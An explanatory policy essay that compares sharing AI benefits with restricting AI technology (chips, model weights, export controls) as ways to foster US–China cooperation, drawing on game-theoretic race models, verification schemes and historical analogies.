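# Sharing AI benefits or restricting AI technology: which better supports cooperation between the United States and China

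## What can be shared or withheld, and what counts as cooperation

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat the technology as a matter of national security. A government that leads in AI can help other countries enjoy some of the benefits (benefit-sharing) or keep the technology from them (restriction). Researchers and officials disagree about which policy makes the United States and China more likely to cooperate on the dangers of AI, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Most of the debate concerns American policy toward China, because the United States is ahead. China's best models trail American ones by several months or more, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. But Beijing faces the same choice, and *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington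 Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) cites reports that the Chinese government is considering tighter controls on exports of its own best models.

The strategic argument for sharing starts with a government's fear that its rival will take all the gains from advanced AI. That fear gives it a reason to hurry, and hurrying usually means less testing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) argues that a credible promise to share the gains makes coming second less bad, so the weaker side has less reason to race. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) makes a moral argument that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. That claim would hold even if sharing did nothing for relations between Washington and Beijing, so it cannot settle whether sharing would help them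 cooperate.

Supporters of restriction argue that a country with a comfortable lead can spend time on safety, and that a rival that cannot catch up may prefer a negotiated limit to a race it expects to lose. They also doubt that shared technology stays in civilian hands, and they think sharing could leave the United States with a stronger competitor and no agreement.

### What goes into AI and what comes out

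An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. A computer trains the model by adjusting the weights as it works through huge amounts of data. Training and running a model both take computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres.

Very few companies can make those chips. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the market at each step of the supply chain. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Factories in Taiwan produce about 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does roughly 90 percent of the packaging that joins these chips to their memory. Three firms supply all the fast memory used beside AI processors, and one firm sells about 86 percent of the processors themselves.

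Ownership of the finished chips is also lopsided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, while Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, so it understates the computing power available to them. Epoch AI doubts that smuggled chips close much of the gap.

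Developers also need data, skilled engineers and training methods, meaning the algorithms and practical know-how behind a successful training run. Dennis and colleagues point out that each of these inputs is of little use without the others. A country with excellent engineers but too few chips cannot train a leading model, nor can one with plenty of chips but too few skilled engineers. A government can therefore hope to hold back a whole industry by withholding one input.

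The usual tool is the export control, a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending goods, software or know-how to a foreign country or person. A US rule of November 2026, for instance, requires a licence to export advanced chips for data centres that sell significant compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Controls can also cover models: *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system in which American officials decide which US models go to the public and which go only to approved users. Because much of the hardware supply chain lies outside the United States, Washington has had to secure the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

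China also has chokepoints. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu shows why such a ban has little to do with price. When an input's price rises by one percent, the product's cost rises by one percent multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise that cost by a tenth of a percent, but having no gallium at all would stop production.

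The things people want AI for are at the other end of the chain. Developers sell access to their models through an app or through an interface that lets other software send requests. Companies and laboratories use the models to make products, such as new medicines. All of this generates profits, which governments can tax.

### Three forms of benefit-sharing, and where power-sharing begins

Dennis and colleagues sort benefit-sharing by the point in this chain at which the giver steps in.

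Sharing resources means passing on the inputs: compute, data, training for engineers, or information about how to train a model. Governments could set up a common pool of compute, much as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN, or they could pay part of the cost when foreign developers rent chips. The recipient can then build systems suited to its own languages and problems, as well as systems that compete with the giver's.

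Sharing access lets more people use a model, through subsidies or lower prices in poorer countries, while the developer keeps the model itself. Price is an obstacle in low-income countries, where a year of ChatGPT's paid version cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in January 2025. A developer can also publish a model's weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone with enough compute can run.

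One way to share AI's benefits is to share the money it earns. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away some of their profits above a very high threshold. The main advantage of money is that recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. But the record on similar promises is poor. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in foreign aid.

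Dennis and colleagues apply the term benefit-sharing to all of this, including transfers that would turn the recipient into a much stronger competitor. A narrower definition is more useful when the two sides are rivals. Benefit-sharing here means deliberate efforts to widen foreign access to AI's economic or social benefits without much changing the balance of power, such as sharing a vaccine designed with AI. Power-sharing means transfers of technology, capability or decision rights that markedly strengthen the recipient relative to the giver, such as handing over the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The boundary is fuzzy and depends partly on the amount. Money is normally a benefit, but a large enough payment that the giver can never take back would give the recipient considerable power.

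What a government can expect in return probably also depends on what it shares. A modest benefit might persuade China to adopt a safety standard, but it seems unlikely to persuade China to give up its own frontier AI programme, since China would then depend on American goodwill for a technology it considers vital. A concession of that size would likely require power-sharing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips with built-in devices for enforcing agreed rules, describes two forms of power-sharing. The leading state could place a copy of its model on other states' secure hardware, without being able to retract it or monitor its use. Or it could grant them a veto over new development, which would give weaker states leverage to ask for a slowdown.

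The most ambitious version is a deal made before anyone knows who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. But once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to give the other its share.

### Eight things to share or withhold

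"Sharing AI" and "restricting AI" are too broad to evaluate as policies, because what happens after a handover depends so much on what is shared.

| Item | Can the giver revoke it? | Can the recipient copy it? | Effect on military power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Only in part, by ending repairs and spare parts | Very hard | Large but slow, since factories take years to build |
| AI chips | No, apart from future deliveries | Very hard | Large in quantity |
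| Remote compute | Yes, at once | No, but the recipient may keep models it trained | Small to large, depending on amount and supervision |
| Model weights | No | Yes, almost free | Large for a frontier model, if the recipient has chips to run it |
| Model access | Yes, at once | In part, by training on the answers | Usually modest, more if unsupervised |
| Safety methods | No | Yes | Usually small, with exceptions |
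| Finished products, such as medicines | Future supplies only | Varies by product | Small |
| Money | Future payments only | Does not apply | Depends on the sum and how the recipient spends it |

AI chips are much harder to copy than model weights. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, finds that no state could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because the plants are too large and complex. Even working openly, China is far behind. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, smuggled in ten times as much usable fast memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would still be about 11 percent of that of Nvidia, the leading American designer. Weights are a computer file and can be copied easily. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how reversible various steps in AI would be, rates the release of autonomous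 models as almost impossible to undo. It also rates new chip production as much easier to track than chips already sold, so a government that ships chips may lose track of them as well as control over them.

Developers can withdraw access to a model by closing accounts, but users can still copy some of its ability through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. According to Fudan University, the American AI company Anthropic warned in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories could use distillation and overseas compute to narrow the gap to a few months. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and so has an interest in the warning, although distillation is a well-known method.

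The ability to revoke shared benefits protects the giver, who can stop if the recipient breaks the deal, but it also gives the recipient a reason to hold back. Dennis and colleagues note that a country that plans around shared resources and then loses them may end up more vulnerable than before. Washington can most easily offer benefits it can later withdraw, so its easiest offers are the least likely to reassure Beijing.

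Military effect is the hardest property to assess, because it depends on how scarce the item already is for the recipient. For chips, the quantities give some indication. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI compute than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Nobody can convert that estimate directly into military strength, but compute is general-purpose, so a government with more of it can train more military models.

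A country that shares safety methods may itself gain when a rival adopts them. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for equivalents in AI. It judges verification (checking claims such as how much compute a training run used) and written protocols (which mostly organise common knowledge) comparatively safe for joint work. It finds shared research infrastructure and tests for dangerous abilities more worrying. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen involves sensitive knowledge, and some safety techniques also make models more useful. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) suggests as a rule of thumb that Americans should probably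 want even an adversary to adopt a method that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

### Who receives it

"Sharing with China" can mean sharing with the Chinese government or with people in China. Chips sold to a state laboratory strengthen the government directly, while a cancer drug helps patients. Most items could do both, because China's national AI programmes promote the same technology in factories, hospitals and schools while its military looks for ways to use it.

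Reaching the Chinese population without going through the government is also difficult. China requires developers to register models and submit them for testing, so a foreign company would need official consent to serve the public at scale. In January 2025, the American companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also excluded China from their services. Open-weight models partly avoid both barriers, but the army can use them as easily as a school can. Medicines and other finished products are the clearest way to benefit Chinese citizens with little effect on military power.

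Sharing AI with third countries, meaning every state other than the United States and China, may do nothing to reassure Beijing and can support restrictions. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States might share AI with other governments in exchange for their help in keeping chips from its competitors. Third countries can also be a route around controls, which is why the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) concerns data centres there. China competes for the same countries with its open-weight models. Akimitsu found that these models accounted for about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to many models, though one platform is a small sample of the world market.

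### Which outcomes count as cooperation

Cooperation here means that rival states change their conduct by agreement. This definition is narrower than that of Bucknall and colleagues, who also count governments that endorse a common goal and then pursue it separately. It also excludes much of the "AI safety in parallel" that Sheehan recommends, in which each country makes its own systems safer out of self-interest. Sheehan thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now. Parallel measures could still prevent a disaster, but they would not be evidence that either sharing or restriction had led the two governments to agree.

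Talks are the weakest observable outcome. Outsiders can see whether officials meet, how often, and whether technical experts attend. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends a regular exchange of information, separate from any bargaining over export controls. Sheehan agrees that the two should be separate, arguing that a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it badly. Talks can reveal whether the other side understands a risk, but they cannot guarantee that it will act.

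An incident channel is a standing line of contact for emergencies, such as an AI system causing damage across a border. The two governments agreed to set one up in September 2026, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Because a channel is easy to announce, a better test of cooperation is whether anyone answers during a real incident.

Agreed limits go further, because each side accepts a rule about what it will build or use. A limit might cover a single military application or all frontier AI development. At the broad end, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward AI that far surpasses humans. Each country could independently check the other's compliance.

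Compliance is a separate outcome from signing an agreement, since states sometimes ignore what they sign. Showing compliance requires evidence that a government held back from something it could have done. A country that stays below a limit on training runs because it has no chips has not complied in any useful sense, and counting this as cooperation would bias the comparison toward restriction. Counting every gain in Chinese capability as a failure of cooperation would be the opposite error, because a more capable China might still keep an agreement.

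Avoiding armed conflict is the most important outcome and the hardest to attribute to any policy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cooperation with limited, mutually accepted verification is unlikely to raise the chance of military escalation and may lower it. This argument is based on incentives, and there is no AI treaty yet to test it on. Rivals can also stay at peace for years through deterrence alone, so the absence of war is evidence of cooperation only where an agreement plausibly helped defuse a particular crisis.

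## A model of an AI race in which both policies can be compared

Supporters of benefit-sharing want to make coming second in the AI race less bad, while supporters of restriction want to lengthen the leader's lead. Comparing the two policies requires a model that includes both how bad it is to come second and how large the lead is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple one that later papers still use as a starting point.

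Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is also its chance of avoiding disaster. A team that takes every precaution (s = 1) never causes a disaster, but it loses to an equally capable rival that takes fewer.

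A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". If the winner causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for the team as a disaster.

The name is a little misleading, because e measures how bad defeat is on a scale that runs from victory down to disaster. When disaster is twice as far below victory as defeat is, e is 0.5. A government could have a high e because it hates its rival, or because it expects the winner to dominate everyone else. If it came to fear disaster more, its e would fall even if it liked its rival no better.

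### How safe the leader can afford to be

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader picks a safety level s. The laggard can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − D. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be about s − D, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects (1 − e)s. So overtaking doesn't pay as long as

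s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, or full safety if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues report the same formula. They assume that all teams have the same e, but with two teams only the laggard's e affects the leader's safety. If the United States is ahead, the e that matters is China's, which measures how bad China thinks losing would be.

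D is in the same units as safety, so the laggard could cancel a lead of 0.2 by giving up 0.2 of its safety. Estimates of the American lead in months therefore don't convert into D. Nobody has measured D or e for the two countries, and the numbers below are only illustrations.

| Case | D | e | Leader's safety | Laggard's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First starting point | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
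| Benefit-sharing halves e | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Restriction doubles D | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Power-sharing halves both | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Restriction raises D and also e | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

From the first starting point, each policy doubles the leader's safety and cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 percent. But if sharing halves the lead as well as the enmity, safety doesn't change. Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" as a way to reduce enmity, but they don't discuss its effect on the lead, which could be large for power-sharing.

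In the last row, restriction leaves the leader less safe than before, because the lead grows by half but enmity grows by 80 percent. Restriction helps only if it lengthens the lead by a larger proportion than it raises enmity. In this example the break-even point is e = 0.75. Sharing helps if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it shortens the lead.

Much of the disagreement about restriction may stem from different estimates of the starting value of e. People who think Beijing already sees an American victory as a catastrophe put e near 1, so they expect restriction to do little harm because it can hardly raise e further. Those who think Beijing could accept second place put e much lower, which leaves more room for restriction to raise it and do harm. The paper excludes enmity above 1, which would mean preferring a disaster to the rival's success.

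### Why a laggard would sign an agreement

So far, each side has only responded to the other, without cooperating. But the model also gives some idea of who would gain from an agreement. Under a deal in which both sides take full precautions and the leader still wins, the laggard would get 1 − e. If e is 1, the laggard would get nothing, the same as it gets from the race, so it has no reason to sign, however large the leader's lead. To interest such a rival, the deal would have to give it a share of the winnings.

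With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the laggard would get 0.5 from the deal and only 0.2 from the race, so it has a good reason to sign. But once the leader has slowed down to full safety, the laggard can cheat by overtaking at a safety level just under 0.8, and get nearly 0.8 instead of 0.5. So even a mutually beneficial agreement needs a way to detect cheating, which the model doesn't include.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* offers a simple way to add an agreement to the model. It sets the value of an agreement that both sides keep at 1 and the value of a catastrophe at 0. If one side breaks the agreement, a race follows, and that side's chance of winning depends on how quickly the other notices. Suppose that winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and the race has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If detection is fast, the side that cheats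 has roughly an even chance of winning, so cheating is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, which is less than keeping the agreement. If detection is slow and the side that cheats wins nine times out of ten, cheating is worth 1.44. Better monitoring can therefore make keeping the agreement worth more than cheating, even if neither the lead nor the enmity between the two sides changes.

The model also leaves out war. Its laggard accepts defeat when it cannot catch up, but a nuclear-armed government has other options. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a state about to lose could sabotage its rival's data centres or fire missiles at them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could each overestimate their own strength, or each fear that the other was about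 to pull ahead, and either belief could make war more likely. A policy that widens the lead might make the leader's AI safer while raising the risk of war, but D/e would reflect only the gain in safety.

The original paper allows more than two teams, but it gives them all the same enmity, so there are no allies or neutral customers. Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 0.9 and enmity is 1, the paper's formula for teams that know each other's strength gives a 70 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 85 percent with five. Sharing could therefore increase the danger if it gives a third country the means to compete at the frontier, but selling that country the use of a finished model would not add a team.

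### Repeated play

In this model the race happens once, so neither side can reward restraint today with restraint tomorrow. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), instead models a repeated exchange. Each period, the leader shares some of its discoveries with the laggard, and in return the laggard stays out of the race.

Sharing knowledge can sustain this bargain when cash payments would fail. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once it is too far ahead for the laggard to threaten it. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, so the leader continues to have a reason to keep its promise. The bargain can survive even if the two sides cannot monitor each other perfectly.

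The size of the lead that best avoids a race depends on the rewards. When early advances in AI are worth little, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out if the laggard is far enough behind. When early advances are valuable and being first matters a lot, the two avoid a race only if the laggard is close enough to force the leader to make a deal. In that case, restriction could remove the leader's reason to bargain by lengthening its lead, whereas in the one-shot model a longer lead never hurts.

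Repeated play also allows restraint without a transfer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that choose their speed at every moment while the limit of what is safe rises steadily. The firms may end up pacing, meaning that both pause until safety catches up. Faster safety progress, a greater hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But racing can remain self-sustaining even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in that model.

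### When luck matters

In the original model, the state with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Each state's chance of winning depends on the gap between the two scores multiplied by a number called decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 73 percent when it is 5, and 98 percent when it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches D/e.

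More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners gives a larger advantage. The atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States went on to spend heavily to build the bomb faster. If AI follows the same pattern, D/e is a poor guide to the early years of the race and a better one near the end.

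Luck also changes a surprising result of the original model, that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 0.9, the formulas give a 55 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability and 70 percent if both teams know both. Armstrong and colleagues also found that, between bitter rivals, openness could be more dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only in very decisive races. In their main example, openness is safer until decisiveness reaches about 6.

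The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. This matters for verification, which can reveal rivals' strength to each other as well as their compliance. But in a race that is very close and nearly over, that knowledge could encourage them to cut corners.

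### Laggards that gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) poses a bigger challenge to restriction. Its payoffs are those of the original model minus 1, so winning is worth 0, losing −e and disaster −1. It also adds time to the model. Each state learns more about the technology as the race goes on, and in every period it can wait or deploy what it has. A state that knows more can achieve the same performance more safely.

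In one example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that deploys its best technology runs an 11 percent risk of disaster. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at a 1 percent risk. Whether it takes the larger risk while behind depends on how much it minds losing (its enmity) and how likely its inferior technology is to work. The paper finds that if both are high enough, the laggard takes the risk, and a race with a clear leader is more dangerous than a tie. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, it waits, and a tie is more dangerous.

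On this account the worst case is a hostile rival that is behind but still capable, and restriction could well produce one if it slows China without stopping it. The model has two ways out, letting the laggard catch up or pushing it so far back that it gives up. Stafford and colleagues caution against reading this as general advice to manipulate the gap, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model lower enmity never raises the risk, at least when the states settle on the safest equilibrium available to them. (An equilibrium is a set of choices that neither side wants to change on its own.)

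Sharing safety methods can also increase the overall danger, even though it seems to be one of the smallest concessions a state can make. If the most powerful version of a technology becomes somewhat safer, states may deploy it when they would previously have held back. In an example with low enmity, states are cautious while full deployment carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent. If research lowers the risk to just below 17 percent, they deploy at every stage of the race, and the overall danger rises. This is less of a concern between bitter rivals, who may well deploy anyway.

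Experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

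This fits both sides' accounts, since players became more careful when ahead and more reckless when behind. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers looked for these patterns only after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hit both countries.

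### A race or a stag hunt

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) of the University of Hong Kong reject the idea of a race and compare AI competition to a stag hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will go after a rabbit. Both outcomes are equilibria, and mistrust is the obstacle to the better one. For the United States and China, the stag would represent avoiding accidents and escalation and gaining from commercial AI.

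One argument for cooperation is that many people can use the same AI model at once, so one country's use takes nothing from another's. This is true of AI's economic benefits, but two countries cannot both have a military advantage over each other. The danger of AI is a better argument for cooperation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if AI far beyond human ability could start a war or escape control, both governments would prefer that nobody build it, although each would build it if the other did.

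The main question is whether a government would hold back if it were sure that its rival would. *Against racing to AGI* examines this with rough payoffs. At first, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so trust would not help. The paper then lowers the payoff from a mutual race to 1, because of the dangers, and the payoff from racing alone to 3, because the winner may not gain complete dominance. With those numbers, racing is still better if the rival races and just as good as holding back if the rival holds back. For the game to be a stag hunt, racing alone must have a lower payoff than mutual restraint.

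Suppose a government gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it expects 3p from restraint and 1 + p from racing, so it should hold back if p is above one half. If the payoff for holding back alone rises from 0 to 0.5, the threshold falls to one third. Benefit-sharing could raise that payoff for Beijing by guaranteeing the loser something, and restriction could raise it for Washington by limiting how far China would get if it broke its word. But cooperation requires p to be above the threshold for both governments, and Beijing may take chip controls as a sign that Washington intends to win, which would make it less confident that Washington will hold back.

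Which game the two countries are playing may depend on how far ahead the leader is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. When the states are close and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. If they fear catastrophe more, they can end up in a stag hunt. Under other conditions, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Reassurance would not help in that case, since the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused. Making defeat less damaging could persuade it to pause, and so could a greater fear of catastrophe.

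## The case that sharing benefits supports cooperation

Promising the loser of an AI race part of the winner's gains would make defeat less damaging. Supporters of benefit-sharing think such a promise could also persuade a rival to make specific concessions and give it less reason to attack. Keeping small promises might make larger ones easier to believe. The main doubts are whether Beijing would believe an American offer and whether Washington could make one without giving up too much.

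### Paying a rival to hold back

The United States could share AI benefits for two strategic purposes. The first is to recruit countries to a coalition for safe AI, whose members would regulate their own developers and keep dangerous systems from spreading. The benefits would compensate members for the burden of these rules. The second is to protect the American lead in AI, which would give American developers time for safety work. China might receive narrow AI models useful mainly for defence, and in return stop certain high-risk projects and agree not to steal American model weights. Taiwan might get firmer military protection in exchange for providing a secure supply of chips and helping to keep them from China.

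Only some of this is cooperation with China. When the United States pays an ally to withhold technology from China, it is paying for restriction. The Marshall Plan is a precedent with a similar limitation. American money and technology helped Western Europe recover after the Second World War and strengthened alliances there, but the Soviet Union refused to take part.

A promise to share benefits as a reward for restraint must exclude a country that races, while a promise meant to make losing tolerable must cover the loser even if it raced. Suppose China has a 20 percent chance of winning a race, and the race has an 80 percent chance of ending without disaster, whoever wins. If China holds back, the United States finishes safely. If victory counts as 1, and disaster or defeat with no share counts as 0, racing without any promise of sharing is worth 0.16 to China. If Washington offers half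 the gains only in return for restraint, China should accept as long as it sees at least a 32 percent chance that Washington will keep its promise. But if Washington promises the loser half even after a race, racing becomes more attractive, and China should hold back only if it is at least about 89 percent sure that Washington will keep its promise.

So a conditional offer can work with much less trust, but someone has to check that China is holding back. The offer could also backfire, because a country that expects benefits in return for slowing down may speed up first to have more to bargain with.

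Beijing also won't make concessions for something it can get anyway. Dennis and colleagues list among the main objections to benefit-sharing that it is redundant because markets already spread AI widely. By January 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, hundreds of millions of times. Prices for leading models were falling too. Subsidies could still help poor countries, but China has its own capable models. Washington can bargain only with things it is able to withhold, such as advanced chips or unreleased models, so offering benefits in exchange for restraint requires some power to restrict access.

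Washington could reduce the risk by restricting what it shares. It could offer a narrow model for drug discovery instead of a general one, cap the speed of access, or share a general model one to three generations old. Old models might be very useful to a country without an AI industry. Few general models would be both useful to China and low-risk to share, because one no better than China's best would add little and a better one would reduce the American lead. Narrow models look more promising, because China could want one for a particular purpose without gaining much in general capability.

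### Whether the winner would keep paying

Suppose the United States promises China a tenth of the income from advanced AI if China pauses its most advanced work. As long as both countries have strong programmes, Washington has a reason to pay, because China could resume. But if American AI then produces new weapons, or defences that make the United States safe from nuclear attack, China can no longer punish a broken promise. Beijing can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal today even though both countries would gain from it. This commitment problem can arise even if the American government that makes the promise is sincere, because a later one may have other priorities.

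Companies face the same temptation. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI was planning to abandon this model to attract investors, well before any profits had reached the cap.

To make promises more believable, governments can put them in a treaty, let an international body or each other's inspectors check compliance, and agree in advance on penalties. They could also place money in escrow, where a neutral party holds it and gives it to the other side if they default. Promises are easier to trust when the recipient can easily tell whether it has received the benefit, as it can with cash. A promise of future military technology is much harder to trust, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe Ronald Reagan's offer to share missile defences.

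Staged exchange is probably the best of these tools between rivals. China would halt a project but keep its chips and staff, and the United States would deliver a first instalment of benefits. Each further step would depend on the last. If the instalments stopped, China could restart the project. This resembles the repeated exchange that Stafford and Trager model, in which the leader keeps sharing because the laggard could rejoin the race. But the threat to restart loses its force if AI improves so fast that a year's pause leaves China too far behind to catch up. The steps therefore have to be short compared with the time it would take China to fall that far behind.

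A transfer that the giver cannot take back avoids the problem of later default. The United States could give China chips, or a copy of a powerful model, before its own power had grown. That shifts the risk to the United States, because China could keep the transfer and continue racing. Financial assets, such as shares in American AI companies, would be less dangerous for the United States to give, but a dominant United States could confiscate them. A joint US–China laboratory would reduce the need for promises by giving both countries the technology at the same time.

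The commitment problem is most severe if winning brings total dominance, and *Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to doubt that it would. The paper cites a five-level security scale on which only the top level protects an AI company against the best-resourced state attackers. Most assessments put the companies at level two or three. A rival that can steal the leading model will not fall far behind for long. Faster development could also cause the leader to lose control of its own systems. If the leader remains vulnerable, the country that is behind keeps some means of enforcing a bargain. Better security at American laboratories, though desirable for other reasons, would therefore make American promises somewhat harder to believe.

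A record of kept promises builds less trust when the promises were easy to keep. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States gives China satellite-tracking data to prevent collisions in space, despite the low trust between them. But collisions harm both countries, and the United States gives up little by sharing the data. China would learn more from seeing the United States keep a promise that it had a strong reason to break. Small exchanges can still train the officials and test the inspection methods that a larger deal would need.

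### Expected trade and the motive to attack

If a government is losing the AI race, its motive to attack may depend on what it expects the winner to do. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that the United States should reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to destabilise Communist Party rule. Otherwise, they warn, China might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan, or merge its AI industry into a single national champion.

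These predictions concern a situation that has never arisen, and the closest historical evidence comes from research on trade and war. Liberal scholars expect trade to keep the peace because war would interrupt it. Realists, who emphasise the struggle for power, expect dependence on a rival to make states feel vulnerable and tempt them to seize what they need. Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, argues that the effect depends on what leaders expect. A state that expects trade to continue has good reason to behave moderately, but one that expects to be cut off may fight before its economy and then its army decline.

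*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) contains three reviews of a book by Copeland and his reply. Copeland gives the example of a country whose economy starts at 100 units. Trade raises it to 110, but the country specialises, so losing that trade would cut it to 85. The country therefore stands to lose 25, more than the 10 it gained. In Copeland's theory, expected trade can matter more than present trade. Germany traded heavily before 1914 but feared exclusion, while the United States and the Soviet Union traded little in 1972 but hoped for more. A modest flow of AI benefits that Beijing expects to grow might therefore restrain it more than a large flow it expects to end.

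Copeland examines 40 periods of great-power politics between 1790 and 1991 and finds that his theory at least partly explains 26. Benjamin Fordham, a reviewer, objects that the sample consists of crises, wars and the years leading up to them, and leaves out long peaceful relationships in which trade may have discouraged war, such as the one between Britain and the United States after 1896.

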